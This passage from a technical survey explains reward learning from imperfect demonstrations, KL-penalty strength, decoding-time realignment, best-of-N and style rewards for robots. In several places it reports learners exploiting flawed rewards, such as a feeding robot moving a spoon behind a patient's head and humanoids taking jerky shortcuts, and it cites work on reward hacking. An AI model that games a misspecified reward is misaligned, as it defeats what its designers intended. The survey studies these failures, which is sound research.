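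T-REX tolerates some errors in the ranking. On Hopper, it still worked with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. When paid volunteers ranked the Atari runs, they ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also learned useful rewards for simulated robots by assuming that a learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones.

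### What the noise measures

D-REX doesn't need a person to provide rankings because it assumes that more noise makes behaviour worse. This was roughly true in the tasks Brown and colleagues tested. But noise makes all of a demonstrator's habits less frequent, including useless ones. If a driver prefers the motorway, random turns shorten the time spent on it, and D-REX may infer that motorway driving is good in itself. A mistake the driver always makes also becomes rarer with noise, so D-REX could reward it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that the assumption may fail in more complex tasks, and instead estimates how skilled the different demonstrators in a dataset are.

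Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and d is the largest difference between the learner's feature expectations and those of the truly optimal policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so returns cannot exceed 100. Even if d is zero, the condition requires the demonstrator's return to be more than 2 points below the best possible return when e = 0.01, and more than 20 points below it when e = 0.1. An improvement is therefore easiest to guarantee over a poor demonstrator, but checking the condition requires knowing the true reward.

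Beating the demonstrator is also a weaker result than finding the right reward, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) points out. Its method requires a different kind of information, an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keeps every reward under which each demonstrator stays within its limit.

### Recent methods and the information they add

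In a long game between two teams, noise is an unreliable guide to quality, and a late clip isn't necessarily better than an early one. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) studied capture-the-flag between teams of robot boats. They compared whole games and used the score and the result to discard any pair in which the noisier game had gone better. They also trained the reward to be higher at the end of a win than at the start of a game, and lower at the end of a loss. Their reward tracked the true score much more closely than D-REX's, including in games better than any in the training data.

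However, they don't report training a policy on this reward. The boats that played on the Charles River in Boston used the cloned policy and won one game, lost one and drew one. The experiments therefore support the claim that the reward extrapolates, but don't show a learner surpassing its demonstrators.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, trained a learner that surpassed its demonstrators. The demonstrators guided a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along only one axis at a time. They knew how to do the task, but the joystick slowed them down. A policy cloned from the demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up an object, while the learner took 12.

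The additional information is that every demonstration ends at the goal, so a state's position in the demonstration shows how close it is to the goal. A state n steps before the end gets a score of δⁿ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.95, a state 30 steps from the goal scores 0.21 and one 10 steps away scores 0.60. The reward for a move is the resulting rise in this score. This reward doesn't depend on the action, so the robot can use movements that the joystick didn't allow.

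An earlier version of this reward pushed the score towards zero in states that only the learner had visited, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead estimate the scores for these states from the learner's own attempts. Suppose the robot starts in a familiar state 30 steps from the goal, makes five moves through unfamiliar states, and arrives in a familiar state 10 steps from the goal. They treat the four states in between as 26, 22, 18 and 14 steps away. They count a state as familiar if, when they run the network several times with random parts switched off, its answers agree about as closely as they do on the demonstrations.

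In a small grid world, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, and went round two sides of a square. The learner could also move diagonally, but of the methods tested, only the paper's method found the diagonal shortcut. This method requires a definite goal state, so it wouldn't suit a task such as writing a good poem.

Other projects use failures. *TW-CRL* (2025) treats the last state of each failed attempt as a trap to avoid, and *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses a demonstrator's retries to identify mistakes and gives those mistakes less weight in cloning. VARL, the method that combines a verifier with a discriminator, uses tests instead of the demonstrations to learn which programs are correct.

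### When the reward is wrong in new states

A learner that outperforms its demonstrator usually does so by reaching states the demonstrator never reached, so the reward has to be right in those states too. Arora and Doshi expected that a learned reward would often only need to be extended to new states. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that the reward can be badly wrong in new states even when it looks excellent on the available data.

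Researchers added different amounts of noise to an expert policy, as in D-REX, and labelled 52,326 pairs of runs using the true reward. The fitted rewards predicted the labels of new pairs well, but policies trained on them often failed.

| Simulated robot task | Correct on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
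| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the one trained on the true reward, so reinforcement learning did not cause the failures.

In the data for the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front. Let x be its distance in front of the mouth, in centimetres. Rewards of −x and −|x| are equal everywhere in front of the mouth, but 20 centimetres behind it (x = −20), −|x| gives −20 while −x gives +20. The learned reward was close to −x, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the data, and the robot folded its arm and spun at speeds that the data didn't cover.

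Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds helped the reaching robot a lot. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the reward depended on it in the wrong way. Leaving out relevant information hurt performance. When the reward didn't account for the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and succeeded only 4% of the time.

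Test accuracy predicted these failures poorly. In one comparison, a reward that was 99.5% accurate led to worse behaviour than one that was 98.5% accurate. Tien and colleagues suggest collecting more varied data and asking for new comparisons as the learner changes. They also tried penalising the learner for moving away from the training data, using a discriminator to measure the distance, but this made performance even worse. They think another form of penalty might work.

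### Goals that nobody demonstrated

The robot that moved the spoon behind the patient's head had learned a goal that no demonstration showed. This can happen even when the reward used in training is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of collecting the coin, and the two goals produce the same behaviour until the coin is moved.

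A designer can also add a goal deliberately. Syed and Schapire's bad demonstrator tried to hit other cars and leave the road, and was good at both. The learner counts as better than this demonstrator only because the designer had decided that collisions were bad. The same demonstrations also fit a reward for hitting cars, and under that reward the learner would have been much worse than its demonstrator.

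## Setting how strongly the reward acts

How far a learner moves from its demonstrators, for better or worse, depends on how strongly it optimizes the learned reward. The main control is the KL coefficient β, which sets how heavily training penalizes departures from the reference policy. Designers can fix β before training, adjust it during training, or use other methods that have nearly the same effect on a finished model.

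### The same rewards at different strengths

The 100 drivers' choices gave rewards of 1.95 for route A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. Suppose a learner's reference policy picks each route equally often. The exponential rule multiplies each route's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 1 the factors are 7, 2 and 1, so the learner reproduces the drivers' shares. Halving β from 1 squares the factors to 49, 4 and 1, while doubling it from 1 changes them to the square roots of 7, 2 and 1.

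| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 1.21 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 1.82 | 0.74 |

These figures show how β sets the reward the learner must gain to justify each extra unit of divergence. Going from the policy for β = 1 to the one for β = 0.5 gains about 0.7 points of reward per extra unit, which is enough when β is 0.5 but not when it is 1. As β approaches zero, the learner takes A every time and the average reward reaches 1.95.

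The objective comes from control theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work from 2005 and 2007, and its use in fine-tuning language models to 2019. At β = 0 the objective does not include the reference policy, so nothing in it stops a language model from losing abilities it had before training.

The reference policy also limits what the learner can do. Because the rule multiplies the reference's probabilities, an option with a probability of zero stays at zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. If the reference policy never takes route D, the learner won't take it either, however high its reward, for any β above zero.

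### Counting the demonstrations twice

In practice, a reference policy rarely picks every option equally often. For a language model, the reference policy has usually already learned from demonstrations through SFT. Suppose the reference is a clone of the 100 drivers, with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the researcher infers the reward from the same drivers. At β = 1, the learner multiplies these shares by 7, 2 and 1, and so takes A on 91% of trips.

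| β | Shares of A, B and C, uniform reference | Shares of A, B and C, cloned reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52%, 28%, 20% | 83%, 13%, 4% |
| 1 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 91%, 7%, 2% |
| 0.5 | 91%, 7%, 2% | 97%, 2%, 0.3% |

The demonstrations count twice, once through the reference and once through the reward. The total strength is 1 + 1/β instead of 1/β, so no finite β reproduces the drivers' own shares. A designer who sets β = 1 to match the drivers will get a learner that favours their most common choices much more strongly than they do.

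*Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by fitting the reward so that the demonstrations are as probable as possible under the whole product, π_ref multiplied by exp(r/β). If the reference splits its trips 50%, 30% and 20%, the fitted rewards at β = 1 are 1.03, 0.29 and 0, and the product gives exactly 70%, 20% and 10%. If the reference already matches the drivers, all three rewards are zero. RARO's derivation starts from the same product, so RARO would also count the demonstrations once if its training followed the derivation exactly.

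A reward fitted this way describes how the drivers differ from a particular reference policy. Combining the rewards of 1.03, 0.29 and 0 with a reference that picks each route equally often would give route probabilities of 55%, 26% and 19%. Chijiwa and colleagues nevertheless want to reuse such rewards, so that a company can replace an outdated language model without repeating its fine-tuning. They proved that the result changes little if the new reference is close to the old one and no response's exponentiated reward is too far above the average. Their method requires running one model besides the new reference, while an earlier method requires two because it calculates the reward from an old model and its fine-tuned version.

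### The scale of the reward

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β:

expected 2r − β · KL = 2 · ( expected r − (β/2) · KL )

Multiplying the whole objective by 2 doesn't change which policy maximises it. With the uniform reference and β = 1, rewards of 3.89, 1.39 and 0 give 91%, 7% and 2%, just as the original rewards do at β = 0.5. Only the ratio r/β affects the result, which is also why a misjudged α changes the learner's behaviour.

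A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. RARO's β was a tenth of PARED's, but RARO's reward lies between 0 and 1, while PARED's has no lower limit. We therefore can't tell from the coefficients alone which learner was freer to move away from its reference policy.

Chijiwa and colleagues fix β at 1 because their reward network learns its own scale. If they set β to 2, training would double the rewards and produce the same policy. Once training on the demonstrations has ended, the reward no longer adapts, so changing β does change behaviour.

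Some training procedures also rescale the reward automatically. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), a study of scientific argumentation by language models, standardises the rewards in each batch by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Doubling every reward therefore has no effect on training. But if the learner's responses become more alike in quality, standardising magnifies the small differences that remain, so the reward can act more strongly late in training even though β hasn't changed.

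### Adjusting β during training

The simplest approach is to train several models with different fixed values of β and keep the best. Some developers set β to zero, which removes the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 did this for tasks with rule-based rewards, while those of Kimi K2 kept the penalty. The penalty slows training, and a rule that checks answers gives a learner fewer chances to exploit errors in the reward.

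An adaptive controller chooses a target divergence instead of a price. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* sets the target at 0.03 and updates β as follows:

- if the measured divergence is above 0.036, multiply β by 1.5, up to a maximum of 0.15;
- if it is below 0.024, divide β by 1.5, down to a minimum of 0.02;
- otherwise leave β alone.

A controller like this can correct for the scale of the reward. With a uniform reference and a target of 0.30, it would settle at β = 1 for the drivers' original rewards and β = 2 for rewards twice as large, and the learner would take A on 70% of trips in both cases. The correction works only within the limits on β. Here the maximum is 7.5 times the minimum, so a reward that is 100 times too large would push the divergence past the target.

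*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, makes gentler adjustments. Let e be the measured divergence minus a target of 0.15. At each step the controller multiplies β by

1 + 0.30 · e + 0.05 · (sum of past e) + 0.10 · (latest change in e)

If the divergence is 0.25, the first term alone raises β by 3%. The sum corrects persistent errors, and the latest change lets the controller react before the divergence has moved far. Engineers have long used this combination in thermostats and motors. *Pixelis* reports that the combination settles faster and overshoots less than reacting to the current error alone.

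Practitioners still have to choose the target divergence, and its value depends on whether they measure divergence per token or over whole responses. *Pixelis* measures it per token, and 0.15 per token adds up to 150 over a 1,000-token response. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, measured it over whole responses and focused on values below 10, because they considered policies beyond that point clearly overfitted to the reward.

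### Why one value doesn't suit every model

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, found that the best fixed coefficient differs from one pair of models to another. Their aim was to run reinforcement learning on a small language model, where it is cheap, and pass the improvement on to a larger one. They took the reward for the larger model from the small model's probabilities:

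log( probability after training / probability before training ) = r/β − log Z

Under the exponential rule, the log ratio of the small model's probability to its reference's equals the reward r that the small model learned from, divided by the β used in its training, minus a constant for each prompt. But r and β can't be separated using the probabilities alone. If the small model were a route planner with a uniform reference, the gap between A and C would be 1.95 if its training used β = 1 and 3.89 if it used β = 0.5. The larger model needs its own coefficient, and nobody can calculate a good value in advance without knowing the scale of its reward.

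Feng and colleagues tried a range of fixed coefficients on competition mathematics. The best one varied between pairs of models, and the reward couldn't be used to find it, because a higher reward went with better accuracy in one pair and worse accuracy in another. They therefore used a controller that adjusts the coefficient based on the average reward of the tokens to which the larger model gives high probability. The controller raises the coefficient by 1% when this average is positive and lowers it by 1% when it is negative, keeping it between 0.5 and 2.5. After an initial period, the average reward moved towards zero. Training this way raised one model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight processors. With the controller, developers don't have to search for the best coefficient for every pair, but Feng and colleagues still list the dependence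 on the pair as a limitation of their method.

### Schedules and resets

Another option is to start with a penalty and gradually remove it. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries, with β at 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Accuracy was about 2% better than with no penalty. Without the penalty, the model's choices lost most of their variety within 40 steps and accuracy stalled, while the model trained on the schedule kept improving past step 100. *ReToolSQL* did not test a small constant β, so the gain may come from having a penalty early on and not from removing it later.

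Designers can also keep β fixed and move the reference. In a reference reset, the learner's current policy becomes the new reference, and training continues from there. If the learner reaches the best policy in every round, then after k rounds

π_k ∝ π_ref · exp( r/β ) · exp( r/β ) · … = π_ref · exp( k · r/β )

so k rounds at β have the same result as a single round at β/k. Starting from a uniform reference with β = 1, the first round gives 70%, 20% and 10%. The reset turns that policy into the reference, and the second round gives 91%, 7% and 2%. The arithmetic is the same as when the demonstrations count twice.

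In theory, then, resets only make the reward stronger. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a large reward model as the standard of quality, trained a smaller reward model on its judgements, and used the smaller one to train language models. The table shows how often the large reward model rated a trained model's summary higher than a reference summary.

| Model | Best fixed β | Reference resets |
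|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

No fixed β matched the resets on the smallest Pythia model, even though a small enough β should lead to the same policy. Ackermann and colleagues then tried a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third, and so on, which in theory has the same best policy in every round as resets. The schedule did better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

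The path that training takes must therefore matter, as well as where it ends. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a long round brings the learner to a policy where small changes to the policy have little effect on the reward, and that the learned reward tends to be more accurate there. The next round's penalty then keeps the learner near that policy, which a weaker penalty towards the original reference wouldn't do. In a run with the small Pythia model, the learned reward's errors did fall towards the end of each round.

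Resets take many more training steps, because each round has to continue after the reward has levelled off. They also don't always help. On a dataset of general instructions, resets scored higher than a fixed penalty for one size of Qwen model (17.4% compared with 16.9%) but lower for two others (27.1% compared with 27.6%, and 49.2% compared with 52.8%).

### Changing the strength of a finished model

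Training a new language model for every β is expensive. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to estimate the effect of a different β from a single trained model. Suppose training used β and the designer would like to see the result for β/λ, where λ is any positive number. By the exponential rule, the policy for β/λ is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )^λ

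The same rule, applied to the model that already exists, gives

exp( r(x, y)/β ) = Z(x) · π_trained(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Substituting this into the first equation removes the reward. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_trained(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )^λ

The ratio measures how much training raised or lowered the probability of each response, and raising it to the power λ amplifies or reduces that change. For a learner trained at β = 1 with a uniform reference, λ = 2 changes response probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% to 91%, 7% and 2%, while λ = 0.5 changes them to 52%, 28% and 20%. At λ = 0 the result is the reference policy. The designer needs both models to make this adjustment but no longer needs the reward.

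Rescaling exactly would require a sum over all possible responses. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the formula to one token at a time. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities, and the formula becomes a weighted sum of the two models' scores:

new logits = λ · trained logits + (1 − λ) · reference logits

This is an approximation, because the correct probability of a token also depends on how much training changed everything that could follow it. Suppose the driver first turns either left, where the choice is between A and B, or right, which leads to C. With λ = 2, applying the formula at each turn gives C a probability of 2.4% instead of the correct 1.9%. The error is small here, but errors may add up over the hundreds of tokens in a response. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models using the approximation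 behaved much like models retrained from scratch.

Generating each token requires running both models, which doubles the time and memory. Averaging the weights of the two models would avoid this, but it performed worse. Liu and colleagues suggest trying several values of λ to find a promising strength, then retraining once at the corresponding β. Alternatively, a developer could keep running both models and set λ separately for each user or task.

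Values of λ above 1 extrapolate beyond what training produced. When Liu and colleagues asked a chatbot how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and advised strongly against it at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but its words ran together and the text stopped making sense. The derivation assumes that the trained model is exactly optimal for its β. No real model is, so a large λ also magnifies training errors.

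### One model instead of two

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, trained a single model to imitate the weighted sum of two models' logits. The two were a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a version of it that had been through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The reinforcement learning took 3,800 processor-hours, while imitating a mixture took only 200 short training steps.

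| Strength λ | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 30.0% | 80.2% | None |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 83.7% | 17% |
| 1 (trained model) | 37.5% | 85.2% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 41.3% | 85.2% | 37% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 85.0% | 42% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 84.0% | 48% |
| 10 | 29.6% | 81.6% | 51% |

Accuracy differs little between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2, and the AIME results are noisy because the competition has only 30 problems. Reinforcement learning had made the model both more accurate and more concise, but when that change is extrapolated beyond λ = 2, answers keep getting shorter while accuracy falls back towards its starting point.

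Zhu and colleagues also built a version with an adjustable λ. They copy the model's bottom layer, insert the copy so that at first it changes nothing, and train only that layer. The model then processes text both with and without the extra layer and mixes the two sets of logits, which uses more memory and slows generation. In one case the layer learned to skip long reasoning, and a negative λ made a 7-billion-parameter model reason for longer than it originally had. Its accuracy rose by nearly 4% on average across three mathematics benchmarks.

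Extrapolation works better for some models than others. Zhu and colleagues applied Liu and colleagues' method with λ = 2 to four chatbots. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the win rate rose by 8 to 13 percentage points for three of them and fell from 15.6% to 9.9% for the smallest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the two smaller models got worse, though the paper lists identical scores for them, which may be a copying error.

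### Steering without training the policy

It is also possible to leave the reference policy untouched and let the reward act only while the model is writing. Mudgal and colleagues train a separate scorer V, which predicts the reward of an unfinished response if the reference model were to complete it. Each next token z then has the probability

π(z) ∝ π_ref(z) · exp( V(z)/β )

For a driver who first turns left or right, V is 0 for right and 1.32 for left, the average of the rewards for A and B. With a uniform reference over the three routes and β = 1, the routes get shares of 69%, 20% and 12%, close to the exact shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. They differ slightly because the exact rule averages the exponentials of the rewards, which gives more weight to the best continuation.

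The designer can change β at any time without retraining, but the scorer has to run for every token. The scorer also worked with a base model it hadn't been trained for. Mudgal and colleagues describe a variant that generates several continuations of a fixed length, keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from it.

The simplest method is best-of-N. The reference model writes N complete responses, the reward scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. N takes the place of β. With N = 1 the reward has no effect, and a larger N makes it stronger. For several years researchers stated that the KL divergence from the reference equals log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper limit:

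KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The limit is 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64, so the divergence grows slowly even as the number of sampled responses quadruples. The actual divergence can be lower than the limit. Suppose there are only two possible responses, one good and one bad, and the reference produces each half the time. Even a learner that always gives the good one has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the reference hardly ever produces the same one twice, which is usual for long texts. Beirami and colleagues also showed that, judged by the same reward, the chosen response beats an ordinary one at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16.

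Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, so doubling the reward has no effect. Drawing three routes at random and keeping the best gives A 70% of the time, B 26% and C 4%. These shares would stay the same if B's reward were 1.90 instead of 0.69, which is almost as high as A's, whereas the exponential rule would raise B's share to nearly that of A. Best-of-N is a safe choice if the scale of the reward is unreliable, but it ignores useful information if the scale is right.

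Generating N responses for each one used takes a lot of compute, and the user sees nothing until all of them are complete. Mudgal and colleagues' variant, which chooses among short continuations, reached similar rewards with up to ten times fewer candidates. Its divergence can reach the limit for a single choice times the number of choices. With four candidates per choice and four choices in a response, that is 4 × 0.64, or about 2.5.

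### Guidance weights for robots

Many robots choose actions with a diffusion or flow policy, a network that starts from random noise and turns it into an action in small steps. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, control the strength of the reward by changing these steps. They label each recorded action as good if its expected return is at least as high as the average for that state, and as bad otherwise. During training they show the network the label most of the time and hide it the rest. The same network can then imitate either all the recorded actions or only the good ones. When the robot acts, each step combines both answers:

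step = general step + w · ( step for good actions − general step )

With a guidance weight of w = 0, the robot copies the recorded behaviour, and with w = 1 it copies only the good part. A higher w goes further in the same direction. The equation has the same form as Liu and colleagues' sum of logits, and under ideal conditions it gives

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · P(good | s, a)^w

so w does the same job as 1/β. The match is looser in practice. If every action is definitely good or definitely bad, the probability on the right is 1 or 0, and raising it to a power changes nothing. Frans and colleagues found that w still affected performance with such labels, which the formula doesn't explain.

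The robot can also aim at a particular goal, such as a position in a maze. The goal then replaces the label, and no reward model is needed. On 24 simulated tasks of this kind, w = 3 gave a higher success rate than w = 1 on 17, the same rate on four and a lower one on three. Many of the differences were small, but in the largest of four point mazes success rose from 4% to 30%. In other experiments, performance improved as w rose, up to a point, and then broke down. Every value of w uses the same trained network, so looking for that point requires more tests but no more training. Frans and colleagues haven't tried the method on a physical robot.

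### Choosing a control

| Control | What it needs | Main cost | What it leaves fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | Reward and reference policy | A training run for each value | The price of divergence |
| Adaptive β | The same, and a target | A training run for each target | The divergence, within limits |
| Reference resets | The same, and a reset interval | Many more training steps | The price within each round |
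| Decoding-time realignment | Reference and one trained model | Twice the time and memory per token | Both models |
| Imitating the mixture | Reference and one trained model | A short training run for each λ | Both original models |
| Value-guided decoding | Scorer for unfinished responses | Running the scorer for every token | The reference model |
| Best-of-N | Reward for complete responses | N responses for each one used | The reference model |
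| Guidance weight | Actions with labels or goals | Running the network twice per step | The trained network |

A developer who will run a model millions of times has good reason to choose training, since the other methods (apart from imitating the mixture) add computation to every response. Someone still looking for the right strength can test many values after a single training run, or without training a policy.

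None of these controls changes what the reward measures. If PARED's eight features are the same for a response with the right date for a treaty and one with the wrong date, the odds between the two are the same as under the reference policy at every β, and best-of-N ranks them equally. To favour the right date, the learner needs a different reward that scores the two responses differently.

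## Combining a learned reward with a task reward

For many tasks, the designer can write part of the reward by hand. A program can check whether repaired code passes its tests, and a short formula can score how closely a robot keeps to a commanded speed. A task reward like this specifies what the learner should achieve, but not how. A humanoid robot trained only to keep to a speed may shuffle or flail its arms, and nobody has a formula for a natural walk. The designer can learn a style reward from recordings of people walking, but then has to decide how strongly each reward should influence the learner.

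Suppose a robot has to run at a commanded speed, but the recordings only show people walking. It can choose between three gaits:

| Gait | Task reward | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Jog | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Sprint | 1.0 | 0 |

### Adding the rewards

Most designers add the two rewards:

reward = w_task · r_task + w_style · r_style

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, used this sum to train animated characters. AMP stands for "adversarial motion priors", where a motion prior is a learned score for how natural a movement is. The style reward comes from an adversarial loop like GAIL's, except that the discriminator sees pairs of consecutive poses instead of states and actions, because recordings of people contain no motor commands. Training pushes its output D towards 1 for recorded pairs and −1 for the learner's, and the style reward is

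r_style = max( 0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)² )

The style reward is 1 when the discriminator's output D is 1, and 0 when D is −1. Once the learner moves exactly like the people in the recordings, the ideal discriminator outputs 0 for everything and the style reward is a constant 0.75.

Peng and colleagues gave both rewards a weight of 0.5 in every task. With these weights, the robot in the example scores 0.575 for walking, 0.55 for jogging and 0.5 for sprinting, so it walks and never reaches the commanded speed. One of their characters likewise couldn't reach the faster target speeds when its recordings contained only walking.

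Raising the task weight to 0.6 and lowering the style weight to 0.4 makes jogging the best gait, and at 0.7 and 0.3 the robot sprints regardless of style. The best gait changes at task weights of about 0.52 and 0.67, but the designer can't know this without first knowing how each gait would score. As with β, the right weight depends on the scale of the rewards, so finding it usually takes several training runs.

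### Weights set by hand

The weighted sum has since moved from animation to physical robots. In *Manipulate as Human*, Ma, Tian and Gao (2025) used five video clips, each less than a second long, to teach a robot arm to hammer. A person swings the hammer back before striking, which stores energy for the blow. A robot trained only on the task reward tends to hold the hammer over the nail and push down. Ma, Tian and Gao set the weights before training, at 0.6 for the task reward and 0.4 for the style reward.

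The best weight can also change during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PhysHSI*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to carry boxes, sit, lie down and stand up. Late in training, the learner began to take shortcuts with fast, jerky movements that would be unsuitable for a real robot. They therefore started with a small style weight, which left the learner free to explore, and gradually raised it. In simulated box carrying, in scenes similar to the recordings, the result compared well with two alternatives:

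| Method | Success | Human-likeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rewards only | 73% | 1.7 |
| Following recorded movements closely | 12% | 4.8 |
| Task and style rewards | 91% | 4.0 |

The task reward is often a weighted sum as well. *DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 terms for a humanoid that walks over rough ground without cameras, with weights from 3 for keeping its feet in the air to −50 for collisions. Removing the style reward made the robot less stable as the terrain got harder, so the recordings helped with stability as well as appearance. But removing the part of training that teaches the robot to estimate its true state from noisy sensors hurt performance more.

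A style weight also applies equally to every recording, whether or not the movement suits the situation. A robot should turn before walking if its target is behind it, and run if the target is far away. In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimated how relevant each recording is to the current situation and weighted it by the exponential of that estimate. They learned the estimates from the moments when the learner did better than expected. This raised the task reward on all five of their simulated tasks, including dodging a ball and dribbling one.

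### A style reward that designers can inspect

With AMP, a designer sees only a number from the discriminator, which doesn't show what the robot should have done differently. Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, replaced the discriminator with a flow-matching model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. They train the model on recorded movements, freeze it, and then calculate the style reward in four steps:

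1. Take the robot's last ten frames of movement, which cover 0.2 seconds.
2. Blend them with noise, using a share τ of the movement and 1 − τ of the noise.
3. Have the model remove the noise, which gives a similar but more natural movement.
4. Reward the robot for staying close to that movement.

If τ is near 1, the result is almost identical to what the robot just did, so the robot learns nothing from the reward. The result is unrelated to the robot's movement if τ is near 0. Cheng and colleagues had to tune τ for each task and used values from 0.4 to 0.8.

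The reward multiplies one factor for each group of measurements, such as joint angles or the positions of the hands and feet:

r_style = product over groups g of exp( −κ · w_g · e_g / ē )

Here e_g is the average squared difference between the robot's movement and the model's, and ē is the typical total difference early in training. The constant κ sets how quickly the reward falls as the difference grows. The designer can look at the model's movement directly and can exclude a group from the reward by setting its weight w_g to zero.

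Cheng and colleagues used this to limit the reward to parts of the body. The table shows how far the robot's poses were from the recordings, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two samples of the recordings.

| Body parts in the style reward | Distance, lower body | Distance, upper body |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| Lower body | 9.0 | 735 |
| Upper body | 112 | 17.5 |

The robot reached its goals in every case, but any body part the reward didn't cover moved very unnaturally. A designer who wants the arms free for other work would therefore have to add another reward for them.

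A frozen model can also serve several tasks. When Cheng and colleagues froze an AMP discriminator trained on one walking task and reused it in another, the distance from the recordings rose from 1.9 to 316, worse than the 233 with no style reward. Like GAIL's discriminator, it was specific to one learner. The flow-matching model gave a distance of 5.4. Since 1.9 is lower still, AMP is the better choice for closeness to the recordings if the designer can retrain it for every task.

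Cheng and colleagues' hardest test was tennis, where the task reward is zero except for about a tenth of a second around contact, so a learner that moves at random rarely earns it. They therefore gave the motion prior the place and time at which the robot should hit the ball, so that the style reward was also higher for a well-timed swing.

| Style reward | Balls hit without this information | Balls hit with it |
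|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | Not applicable |
| AMP | 3% | 59% |
| Score matching | 2% | 80% |
| Flow matching | 7% | 81% |

Score matching, an earlier method, also uses a frozen model. Most of the improvement came from giving the prior information about the ball, since all three methods failed without it and flow matching did no better than score matching when both used it. The robot made a clean hit with the requested stroke on only 48% of balls. Because the model starts from the robot's own movement, the reward tends to reinforce whatever the robot already does, and some learners settled on the forehand.

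For tennis, Cheng and colleagues combined the rewards with hand-set weights of 1 for the task, 0.7 for style and 0.3 for smooth movement. They first calculated how much better or worse than expected each action was under each reward, then standardised these values so the weights didn't depend on the rewards' scales.

### Keeping the task above a threshold

It is often easier to say how much task performance one would give up for style than to choose a weight. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, let the designer state this directly. Their method, ConsMimic, solves the problem

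maximise v_style, subject to v_task ≥ q · v_best

where v_style and v_task are the learner's expected returns under each reward, v_best is the best task return so far, and q is a fraction that the designer chooses. With q = 0.9, the robot in the example may jog or sprint, and it jogs because jogging has more style.

To find such a policy, ConsMimic uses a multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable price for falling short:

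objective = v_style + λ · ( v_task − q · v_best )

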